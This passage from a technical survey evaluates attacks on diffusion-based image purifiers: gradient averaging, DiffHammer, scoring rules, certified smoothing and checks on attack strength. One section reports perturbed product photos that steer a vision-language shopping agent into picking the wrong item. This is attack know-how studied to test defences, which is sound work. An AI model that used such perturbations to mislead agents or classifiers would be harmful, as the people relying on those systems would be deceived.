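where $P_r$ is the purifier with random numbers $r$. Wang and colleagues, who built the DiffHammer attack, purified each attacked CIFAR-10 image ten times with DiffPure. For 46.3% of the images, some of the ten purifications gave the right label and others a wrong one. Clean images vary too. The classifier was right on 90.98% of their purifications, but only 76.56% of the images got the right label all ten times.

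The attacker is trying to raise the probability that an attack succeeds, and the evaluator has to decide how high that probability must be before the defence counts as beaten.

### Averaging the gradient over draws

EOT, short for expectation over transformation, estimates the attacker's gradient by averaging over $N$ random runs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(P_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(P_{r_i}(x)),y\big)$$

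The error in this estimate shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose the true average gradient at one colour value is +1 and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the estimate, which is right 58% of the time with one draw, 74% with ten and 98% with 100.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure and GDMP on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. Increasing the number of random draws per step from one to ten lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.93%. Running this longer attack on 1,024 ImageNet-sized images took about a week on eight graphics cards.

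Kassis and colleagues estimated the gradient for one image 20 times and measured how much the estimates varied. The variation fell steeply as the number of draws per estimate rose to about 64, and slowly after that. They consider ten draws workable and recommend at least 64 where accuracy matters. A long attack needs fewer draws per step, because each step uses new draws and the errors partly cancel. That may be why Li and colleagues gained only 0.2 points by increasing their draws from 20 to 40.

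### Choosing which purifications to attack

Wang and colleagues object to averaging gradients across random purifications of an image because the gradients may partly cancel. Some purifications of a cat, for example, might be easiest to push towards one breed of dog and others towards another. DiffHammer therefore looks for the largest group of purifications that a single perturbation can defeat.

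At each step it purifies the image ten times and computes the classifier's gradient at each purified image, which is cheap because it doesn't go back through the purifier. It then searches for one shared change that would make the classifier err on as many of the ten as possible. Each purification gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the shared change would defeat it. Finally, DiffHammer sends the weighted sum back through a single representative purification $\hat P$:

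$$g \approx J_{\hat P}(x)^\top\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=P_{r_i}(x)}$$

This replaces ten compute-intensive backward passes with one by assuming that the purifier's Jacobian is similar across draws. The approximation weakens the attack only slightly. Running all ten backward passes lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points, whereas leaving out the purifier's gradient raised it by 27.4.

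In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy, averaged over purifications, to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under PGD. DiffHammer came close to its best result within about 20 steps.

### The same error chance under different scoring rules

Suppose the attacked image of a ship has a 10% chance of being misclassified after each purification. An attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the defender instead purifies ten copies and returns the most common label, a wrong label can win outright only if at least six copies are misclassified, which happens in about one in 7,000 votes. Five-five ties, broken at random, raise the error rate to about one in 1,100.

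Voting helps only when the right label is the most likely prediction. If each copy has a 60% chance of being misclassified and all the wrong copies agree on a label, a vote of ten copies is wrong about 73% of the time, and a vote of 100 is almost always wrong. If the errors are spread over several labels, the right label can still win with 40% of the votes.

The next table compares three imaginary defences. All wrong copies of an image share one label, and ties are broken at random.

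| Defence | One purification | Right on all ten | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has a 10% error chance | 90% | 35% | 99.9% |
| One image in ten always fails, the rest never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Every image has a 60% error chance | 40% | 0.01% | 27% |

A test with one purification per image can't distinguish between the first two defences. Over several hundred images, it still gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling such tests statistically invalid. But it doesn't measure how the errors are distributed among the images, which affects how often an attacker who can retry will succeed.

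To predict the result of $M$ submissions, Wang and colleagues prove, an unbiased estimate needs at least $M$ purifications of the image. If $n$ of $N$ purifications fail, the estimated chance of surviving all $M$ submissions is

$$\binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

With one failure in 20 purifications, for example, the chance of surviving ten submissions is 50%.

### The scoring rules in published tests

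The original DiffPure evaluation and most later ones purified the finished adversarial image once. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of ten purifications fails, and check this at every step of the attack. Kassis and colleagues report both this worst-of-N accuracy and the accuracy of a majority vote.

Their results for a standard attack with exact gradients appear below. They used 256 images per dataset and purified each image ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet.

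| Test and classifier | Purifier | Clean, one purification | Robust, worst-of-N | Clean, vote | Robust, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 91.80% | 7.03% | 92.19% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.63% | 21.09% | 77.34% | 32.81% |
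| ImageNet, 4/255, DeiT-S | GDMP | 69.14% | 20.70% | 75.00% | 32.83% |

An adversarially trained classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so its robust accuracy doesn't depend on the scoring rule. In the original DiffPure comparison, adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 and DeiT-S networks reached 39.25% and 35.50%, respectively. DiffPure's robust accuracy is lower than both, even with a vote.

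Voting over more copies improves accuracy. With 128 copies, DiffPure's accuracy rose to 47.72% and GDMP's to 32.81%, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 draws. DiffPure's worst-of-128 accuracy was 17.58%, about the same as its worst-of-ten accuracy. These figures apply only to perturbations within the usual budget. Low-frequency perturbations outside that budget defeat the vote almost completely.

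The worst-of-N column exaggerates the effect of the attack because the clean accuracy beside it comes from a single purification. When Wang and colleagues required all ten purifications of a clean image to be classified correctly, clean accuracy fell from 91% to 76.56%. Their worst-of-ten result under DiffHammer, 22.66%, should therefore be compared with 76.56% rather than 91%.

The other problem is that the evaluation checks for errors at every step. An attack of 100 steps with ten purifications each gets up to 1,000 chances to produce an error, not ten. If each purification of an image had a 0.1% chance of producing an error, the image would count as broken 63% of the time, though an attacker who submitted it ten times would succeed only 1% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this by letting the attack continue after the first error and then scoring the final image with fresh random draws.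 The same problem affects Kassis and colleagues' figure of 35.16% for DiffPure with a single purification, because the attack purifies the image once at every step and stops at the first error.

### Why AutoAttack can mislead

Liu and colleagues point out that even AutoAttack's version for randomised defences accepts a perturbation as successful after a single wrong label. Suppose that early in the attack, an image has a 10% chance of being misclassified. Over the next ten checks, there is a 65% chance of at least one wrong label, and AutoAttack then saves that perturbation. When the evaluator purifies the saved image again, the classifier labels it correctly nine times out of ten. If the attack had continued, it might have raised the chance of error to 60%.

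Liu and colleagues changed the code to purify each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% they had found with PGD. For a similar purifier with DDIM sampling, accuracy fell from 50.20% to 40.62%. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients instead of AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. In their tests, ADP's robust accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD.

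An evaluation can also make the defence look weaker than it would be against a single submission. This happens if the evaluator reads the result from AutoAttack's running count, which treats every chance misclassification as a successful attack, instead of purifying the saved images again.

Kassis and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' rule differently, saying that it counts an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications of the final image fails. The numbers don't fit that description, because such a rule would have pushed DiffPure well below its accuracy under PGD, and the 40.97% that Kassis and colleagues quote for GDMP is Liu and colleagues' ordinary PGD result. The drops to 30.86% and 10.55% described in the previous section therefore reflect a stricter scoring rule as well as better gradients, which makes them weaker evidence of faulty gradients than they appeared to be.

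### Which rule fits which use

A spammer can send the same image thousands of times and needs only one copy to get through. If each copy has a 1% chance of being misclassified, that takes 100 attempts on average. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If $p$ is the chance of a correct label, the chance of $N$ correct labels in a row is $p^N$, which falls towards zero for any $p$ below 1. The spammer may not need a perturbation, since nearly a quarter of clean images were misclassified at least once in ten purifications. The relevant score for a spam filter is therefore worst-of-N with a large $N$.

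Random purification can even make a robust classifier less robust. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own, however often the attacker resubmitted an image. With DiffPure in front of it, robust accuracy fell to about 52% averaged over purifications and 35% when counting the worst of ten.

A vote only delays an attacker who keeps trying. With ten copies and a 10% error chance per copy, an attacker who makes 1,000 submissions has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues found the same weakness in randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. As the number of attempts grew, its accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

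Wang and colleagues' example of a limited attacker is someone trying to get past a face-recognition login that allows five attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of causing an error, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 41%, so the evaluator should score five purifications, not one or 1,000. The CIFAR-10 tests probably overstate this risk because they count any wrong label as a success, while an intruder has to be mistaken for one particular person.

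A car that had to act on a single camera frame would get one random draw, and the attacker couldn't ask for another, so average accuracy over purifications would be the right measure. Fragile images should count towards that average if the car meets them as often as they appear in the test set, although Kassis and colleagues object that a few of them can dominate it. In practice, a car sees the same sign in many frames. This resembles worst-of-N if one wrong frame can trigger the brakes, or a vote if the software combines frames.

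Time also limits how many copies of an image a defence can purify. On an A100 graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128. One copy of an ImageNet image took about 7 seconds and eight took 25. All of these times would be too long for a car, though a mail filter might tolerate the shorter ones. Wang and colleagues add that voting makes a random defence behave more like a deterministic one, which may reduce the protection that randomness provides.

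### Whether randomness is the real defence

Liu and colleagues argue that the robustness of diffusion-based purification comes mostly from its randomness. They tested a DiffPure-style purifier with DDPM sampling and gave the attacker different amounts of information about the noise.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (the usual white-box attack) | 47.27% |
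| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during the reverse steps | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Most of the robustness disappears once the attacker knows every random draw. With DDIM sampling, which adds no noise in the reverse steps, knowing the starting noise was enough to remove nearly all the robustness. If that noise protected the classifier by drowning out the perturbation, it should do so whether or not the attacker knows it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier is poor at removing perturbations, and that the defence works because the attacker can't find the best attack direction for a draw that hasn't happened yet.

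Liu and colleagues tested whether random gradients merely hamper the attacker's search, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. They limited the noise to 128 known sets and averaged the gradient over all of them, so the attacker knew every possible draw. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single known set. This suggests that no single direction works well for every draw, and that some of the protection is therefore real. But they computed each direction in a single gradient step, and a longer search might find one that works better across the draws.

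Lucas and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. DiffPure kept 67% robust accuracy in their tests with a fixed seed and 88% with fresh noise, so they credited most of its robustness to the denoising. Their attack was probably too weak to establish this, since 88% is about DiffPure's accuracy on clean images. They also describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random part, although the reverse steps add noise too. If their fixed seed didn't control that noise, the "deterministic" version was still partly random.

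If Liu and colleagues' account is right, more randomness should help. Adding an extra noisy correction to DiffPure's reverse steps raised its robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. That fits their account, but the attack used ten draws both with and without the correction, so the extra noise may only have made the attack's gradients worse. To improve the removal itself, they also trained the purifier on perturbations reshaped to look like Gaussian noise. Under the stronger attack with 200 steps and 20 draws, this training raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% on CIFAR-10, but a similar purifier on ImageNet gained only half a point.

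Liu and Wei describe the proper treatment of randomness as still under debate, and part of the disagreement is about what the attacker can do. Fresh noise protects against an attacker who gets one attempt but helps one who can retry. Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the seed, which makes resubmitting the same image useless. If the seed leaks, however, the last row of the table applies, at 16.80%. Deriving a secret seed from each image would avoid using the same noise for every image, but an attacker could then get a fresh draw by changing one pixel by one step.

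## Choosing the perturbations to test, and what a proof covers

Every robust accuracy applies to a particular set of perturbations. Most of the tests so far used the set of all changes of at most 8/255 or 4/255 per colour value. This set is easy to define and search, but an attacker has no reason to stay inside it. For example, moving the edge between a black area and a white one by a single pixel changes the values along the edge by 1, about 32 times the 8/255 limit used for CIFAR-10, yet a viewer would hardly notice.

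### Changes limited by appearance

Attacks that adjust each pixel separately tend to produce fine texture. Kassis and colleagues built a low-frequency attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. It blurs the image with several filters and learns separate averaging weights for each pixel, so it can change the image most where a viewer is least likely to notice.

The attack must keep the altered image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network computes for them, but it has no norm budget. Kassis and colleagues ran it against a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

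| Test and classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.54% | 0.00% | 73.05% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 0.00% | 71.88% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19% | 2.73% | 93.36% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 3.13% | 92.19% | 0.39% |

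Under the usual ℓ∞ budget, the same votes had left DiffPure with 47.72% on CIFAR-10 and about 30% on ImageNet.

Smooth, low-frequency perturbations probably survive DiffPure more because of its denoiser than its noise, since a smooth change of shade looks like part of the scene. Kassis and colleagues say the noise masks fine texture more easily than smooth changes, but that can't be the whole reason, because Gaussian noise hides any two patterns of the same ℓ2 length equally well. Two measurements in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* support the denoiser explanation. SSNI, a purifier that estimates from each image how much noise to add, raised its estimate by only about 1% when a photograph contained a low-frequency perturbation. A diffusion purifier left a median of 91% of such perturbations' energy in the photograph.

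The two budgets aren't comparable. An image within the LPIPS limit may differ from the original by far more than 8/255 at some pixels, and Kassis and colleagues say that smooth changes allow larger perturbations. The fall from 47.72% to 3.13% could therefore come from the smoothness, the size or both.

They reply that the attack does have a limit, though a perceptual one. They point out that Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure against an attack without a norm budget, which shifts pixels, and that DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which the 0.05 threshold kept changes imperceptible, and they show example images. This answers the charge that the attack is unlimited, but the two accuracies still can't be subtracted from each other. The attack also optimises the image against LPIPS, which is itself a neural network and might be fooled, so a test with human viewers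 would be stronger evidence.

The results don't favour adversarial training over purification either. Accuracy was only 0.78% when Kassis and colleagues used an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. The attack does undermine DiffPure's claim to work against any type of perturbation. The pixel-shifting attack, run with exact gradients, also defeated the vote, although it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures.

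### Blur, patches and distortion

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *NAPPure* that earlier purifiers were designed for perturbations that an attacker adds to the image. Blurring, bending or partly covering an image works differently, and can change the pixel values so much that natural-looking images of several classes lie within the same distance.

Their defence assumes that the attacker applied a known kind of transformation $T$ with unknown settings $\theta$, and it searches for the clean image and the settings together:

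$$\min_{x,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\sigma n)-x\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\,\phi(\theta) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|x_a - T(x,\theta)\|_2^2$$

$D$ is a diffusion model's denoiser and $n$ is random noise. The first term is small when the denoiser can recover the proposed image $x$ from a noisy copy, a sign that $x$ looks natural. The second penalises strong transformations. The third penalises differences between the transformed $x$ and the incoming image $x_a$. NAPPure usually takes 500 steps, and each step updates the image, then the settings.

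For an added perturbation, $T(x,\theta)$ is $x+\theta$, so for any $x$, some $\theta$ reproduces the input exactly. If the defence also drops the penalty on $\theta$, only the first term remains. Nan and colleagues identify this as the objective of an earlier purifier. Fully optimising it would produce the most natural-looking image, regardless of the input. The purifier stays near the input only because it starts there and stops early.

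Nan and colleagues attacked 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The blur used a 5-by-5 filter, and the patch covered 7 by 7 pixels at the centre of a 32-by-32 image. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Signs, blur | Signs, patch | Signs, distortion | CIFAR-10, blur | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
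| None | 57.42% | 13.67% | 1.56% | 9.57% | 10.74% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training on the same type | 61.72% | 19.92% | 19.72% | 20.11% | 76.37% | 14.25% |
| DiffPure | 61.52% | 46.29% | 21.88% | 59.38% | 69.73% | 23.06% |
| NAPPure, told the type | 86.91% | 74.22% | 51.37% | 66.40% | 76.75% | 48.24% |
| NAPPure, not told the type | 76.17% | 57.23% | 37.37% | 60.54% | 76.37% | 25.39% |

Knowing the perturbation type matters most for distortion. When NAPPure isn't given the type, it is only two points better than DiffPure on distorted CIFAR-10 images. It can still choose only among the four kinds of perturbation its designers supplied, including added ones. When an attack on the traffic signs combined weaker forms of all four, this version reached 54.49%, compared with 30.00% for DiffPure.

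The attacks were probably too weak to establish these levels. Nan and colleagues describe them as white-box, but DiffPure kept 79.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against added perturbations of 8/255 in the same experiments, whereas attacks with exact gradients had reduced it to about 46%. NAPPure's figure for added perturbations is 82.81%, nine points above the leaderboard's best model, and its 500 optimisation steps are harder to differentiate through than DiffPure's 100 denoising steps. The comparison still shows that a purifier designed for one kind of change can leave another in place, but it is unknown how much of NAPPure's advantage would remain under a stronger attack.

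### Visible changes to a photograph on a web page

An attacker who controls a picture on a shopping site may not need to hide the perturbation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November 2026, tests an AI agent that picks one of five products from a screenshot of a shop page. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. To make the agent choose one wrong product, the attacker changes each colour value in that product's photograph by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the originals, so the right choice was still clear.

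The first attacker knows the agent's model but not the filter in front of it. Some of this attacker's perturbations are built to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply. The second attacker also knows the filter and optimises the perturbation through it, using BPDA for JPEG. "Clean cost" in the table is how much the filter reduces accuracy on unaltered pages.

| Filter or purifier | Clean cost, points | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
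|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion purifier, extra noise where the model attends | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise elsewhere | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With JPEG, the agent chose correctly on 24 of the 60 attacked pages when the attacker didn't know the filter, and on five when the attacker did. The diffusion purifiers kept much more accuracy, but the attack on them averaged over only two noise draws per step and ran for 60 steps, whereas Li and colleagues used 20 draws and 200 steps against DiffPure. The screenshot study reports its figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds, so the 80.8% in the last row may be due as much to the difficulty of finding a perturbation that works as to a better defence.

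An attacker can also weaken a filter's protection without knowing its exact setting. In a second task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. With JPEG compression at quality 20, the agent's accuracy was 66.9% against perturbations built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. The filter had looked stronger in the first of these tests because quality 20 was outside the range the attacker had prepared for.

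The choice of clean images matters too. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, which does little harm when the task is to recognise a large object. On the photographs with text, shrinking the input lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution, with a vote over 20 draws, lowered it by 4.0 points.

### Proving that no perturbation works

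More tests can add more kinds of attack, but they can't rule out one that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing can, within a limited distance. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Write $p$ for the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $\sigma$ for the noise's standard deviation on the 0-to-1 colour scale. A theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 says that, if $p$ is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

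$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in ℓ2 length can change the winning label. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. $R$ is the certified radius.

The proof compares the noise around the original image with the noise around the altered one. These are two identical clouds of points whose centres are a distance $r$ apart, where $r$ is the length of the perturbation. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily, so a label that is common in one can't be rare in the other. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation separates the right label from the wrong ones, and the probability of the right label falls to

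$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, could lower the probability of the right label from 99% to 63% at worst, so the right label would still win the vote.

The classifier can be any function, so the method suits purification. In denoised smoothing, a denoiser cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The theorem applies to the two combined as a single function, so a poor denoiser lowers $p$, and therefore the radius, but doesn't invalidate the proof. The proof also doesn't depend on gradients, and the guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how long they search.

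DiffPure with a vote over many copies is already a smoothed classifier of this kind, because everything after the first step depends only on the noisy copy and fresh random numbers. Its usual CIFAR-10 noise corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.17. If 128 copies all got the same label, and the defender accepted a one-in-1,000 chance that the proof fails, the certified radius would be about 0.27. GDMP does not qualify, because its guidance uses the original input at every step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tries to recover a guarantee for guided purifiers by adding noise to the guidance too and capping the total information taken from the image.

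### How far the guarantee reaches

The usual ℓ∞ budgets allow perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 6.1 on ImageNet. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.58 is a third of the CIFAR-10 length and less than a tenth of the ImageNet length. It guarantees the label against any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.38/255 on ImageNet. A patch has an ℓ2 length much greater than this radius. For example, changing each of the 147 colour values in a 7-by-7 square by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1.

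Running more copies isn't a practical way to reach such distances, because the defender has to estimate $p$. If 100 out of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.25$. With 100,000 out of 100,000, the radius is 0.95. Certifying 1.74 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label.

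For a given $p$, more noise increases the certified radius but hides more of the picture. At $\sigma = 1$, $p$ would need to be only 0.96 to certify 1.74, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the whole range from black to white. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of $\sigma$ instead of the label, so a second smoothed model chooses $\sigma$, with its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two proofs' chances of failing add up.

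*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier and certified the correct label for 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. That is higher than the top robust accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard, 59.68%, but the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations twelve times as long in ℓ2 norm.

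Sun and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods on ImageNet, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, they report gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods that vary the noise, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The CIFAR-10 gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%.

Other recent work improves the classifier or the estimate of $p$. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on images for which the denoiser has misestimated the noise. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%, but MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to denoise than photographs.

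*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method that used the same kind of noise. The radius is measured in ℓ1, the sum of all the absolute changes, and changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 length of 96. The method also certifies nearly ten times faster by replacing sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, but the result is a proof about the real network only if the approximation's error has a proven bound.

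Sun and colleagues use about 100 noisy copies of an image for a prediction without a certificate, and certifying a radius takes many more. Their second model adds about 60% to the computation. To limit computation, they denoise each copy in one step instead of DiffPure's 100. Extra steps can even hurt, because random reverse steps add variance and make the votes less consistent. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* found that voting over five denoised versions instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

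Kassis and colleagues don't test certified defences because the certified radii are small, the computation is prohibitive, and imperceptible changes can fall outside the radius. These are good reasons not to rely on a certificate alone. But certified accuracy is the only accuracy reported for a purifier so far that a better attack can't lower, provided the perturbations stay within the radius.

### Whether a general guarantee is possible

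A proof for purifiers might cover more if it used more knowledge about images. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that natural images occupy a small, smooth part of the space of all pixel values. Its defence uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. A classifier predicts the label from the code.

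The theorem compares this classifier with an ideal one that labels images as people do and never changes its answer within a distance $\tau$ of the clean image. It also assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds the clean image with an error of at most $\kappa$, and that the real classifier agrees with the ideal one about the rebuilt picture for every possible code. Then a purifier exists that protects the label against any perturbation of up to

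$$\frac{\tau - \kappa}{2}$$

The purifier looks for a correction, also no larger than $(\tau-\kappa)/2$, that brings the rebuilding error down to $\kappa$. The perturbation and the correction together move the image by at most $\tau - \kappa$, and rebuilding it adds at most $\kappa$, so the rebuilt image lies within $\tau$ of the clean one. Within that distance, the ideal and real classifiers both give the right label. On MNIST, people tolerate changes of about 85/255 per pixel. If the rebuilding error were 15/255, the guarantee would cover perturbations of up to 35/255.

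No such ideal classifier is available. Agreement on every code is also a very strong assumption, because an attacker would look for codes where the two disagree. Yang and colleagues train the autoencoder and classifier together to encourage agreement, and search for the correction with gradient steps. They describe this as an approximation of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't certify the network they tested.

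Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) proves that detecting attacks is no easier than undoing attacks half as large, if the defender has unlimited computation. Suppose a classifier comes with a detector that accepts a clean image and rejects every misclassified image within a distance ε of it. If an attacker moves the clean image by up to ε/2, the defender can search everything within ε/2 of the result for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean image is in range. Any image it finds is within ε of the clean image, so its label must be right.

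This procedure is itself a purifier, although no computer could carry out the search. The theorem assumes a detector that is robust at distance ε, and the resulting classifier is robust only at ε/2. In practice, the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector that caught every error on 85% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, eleven points above the best on the leaderboard. Tramèr applied this test to 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond the state of the art. Those detectors could have been an unrecognised breakthrough, but more plausibly the attacks used to test them were too weak.

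*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) sets no perturbation budget. The attacker sends a batch of arbitrary inputs and wins if the defender mislabels more than a small share of them without flagging the batch. The defender must rarely flag natural batches. Both sides have limited computing time and training data, and the defender may keep some information secret. A defence by detection can only flag the batch, while a defence by mitigation can also change the answers.

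For classification, they prove that a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by mitigation exists. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender labels the batch with and without the mitigation and raises the alarm if too many labels differ. On natural inputs, both sets of labels are mostly right, so they mostly agree. On an attacked batch, either the mitigation itself raises the alarm or its labels are mostly right. In the second case, if the model is often wrong without the mitigation, many of its labels must differ from the mitigated ones.

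The other direction, from detection to mitigation, is weaker than it sounds, because the "mitigation" in the proof just returns the original labels together with the alarm. It doesn't recover the right label, as a purifier must and as Tramèr's exhaustive search does. Both conversions are efficient. Going from detection to mitigation keeps the guarantee exactly as strong, while the reverse makes it a few times looser.

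None of this settles whether either kind of defence exists for photographs. Gluch and colleagues also prove that, given a quadratic gap in computing resources between attacker and defender, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders in a class, but they don't show which one a given task has. They cite a 2020 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a defence against arbitrary inputs exists if the classifier comes from a family of limited complexity and may leave inputs unclassified.

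In generative tasks, many different outputs can be correct, so comparing two answers no longer reveals an attack. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which an attacker can use the published model to produce a problem slightly too hard for that model, encrypted so that it looks like any other input. No detector can recognise the problem, but a defender can solve it by learning from a few more examples after receiving it.

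In this formal example, extra computation at inference time makes a defence stronger than any fixed model, as Croce and colleagues had hoped it would for purifiers. The proof relies on an artificial task and several strong cryptographic assumptions, and it does not carry over to image classification.

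## Checking that the attack itself works

Certificates cover only small perturbations. For larger ones, testers can measure a purifier's robustness only by attacking it. High accuracy under attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. To tell which, testers run extra experiments whose results they can predict. An unexpected result usually indicates a fault in the attack.

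*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist of such experiments. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines thirteen defences published at three leading conferences. By then nearly all designers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen using existing techniques. They also recorded what first made them suspicious of each result.

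### Larger budgets and more steps

A larger budget can only help the attacker, so accuracy should fall as the budget grows and eventually reach zero. At half the colour range, where an attacker can turn every image grey, a deterministic CIFAR-10 classifier can be at most 10% accurate. One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble of networks by Verma and Swami, was still nearly 40% accurate at that budget. Its designers had plotted accuracy against budget and took the downward slope as evidence that their gradients were sound.

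Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which passed each network's output through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing part of the chain and changing the loss lowered accuracy from a claimed 57% to under 20% for perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). Targeting each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starting points per label, lowered it to under 5%.

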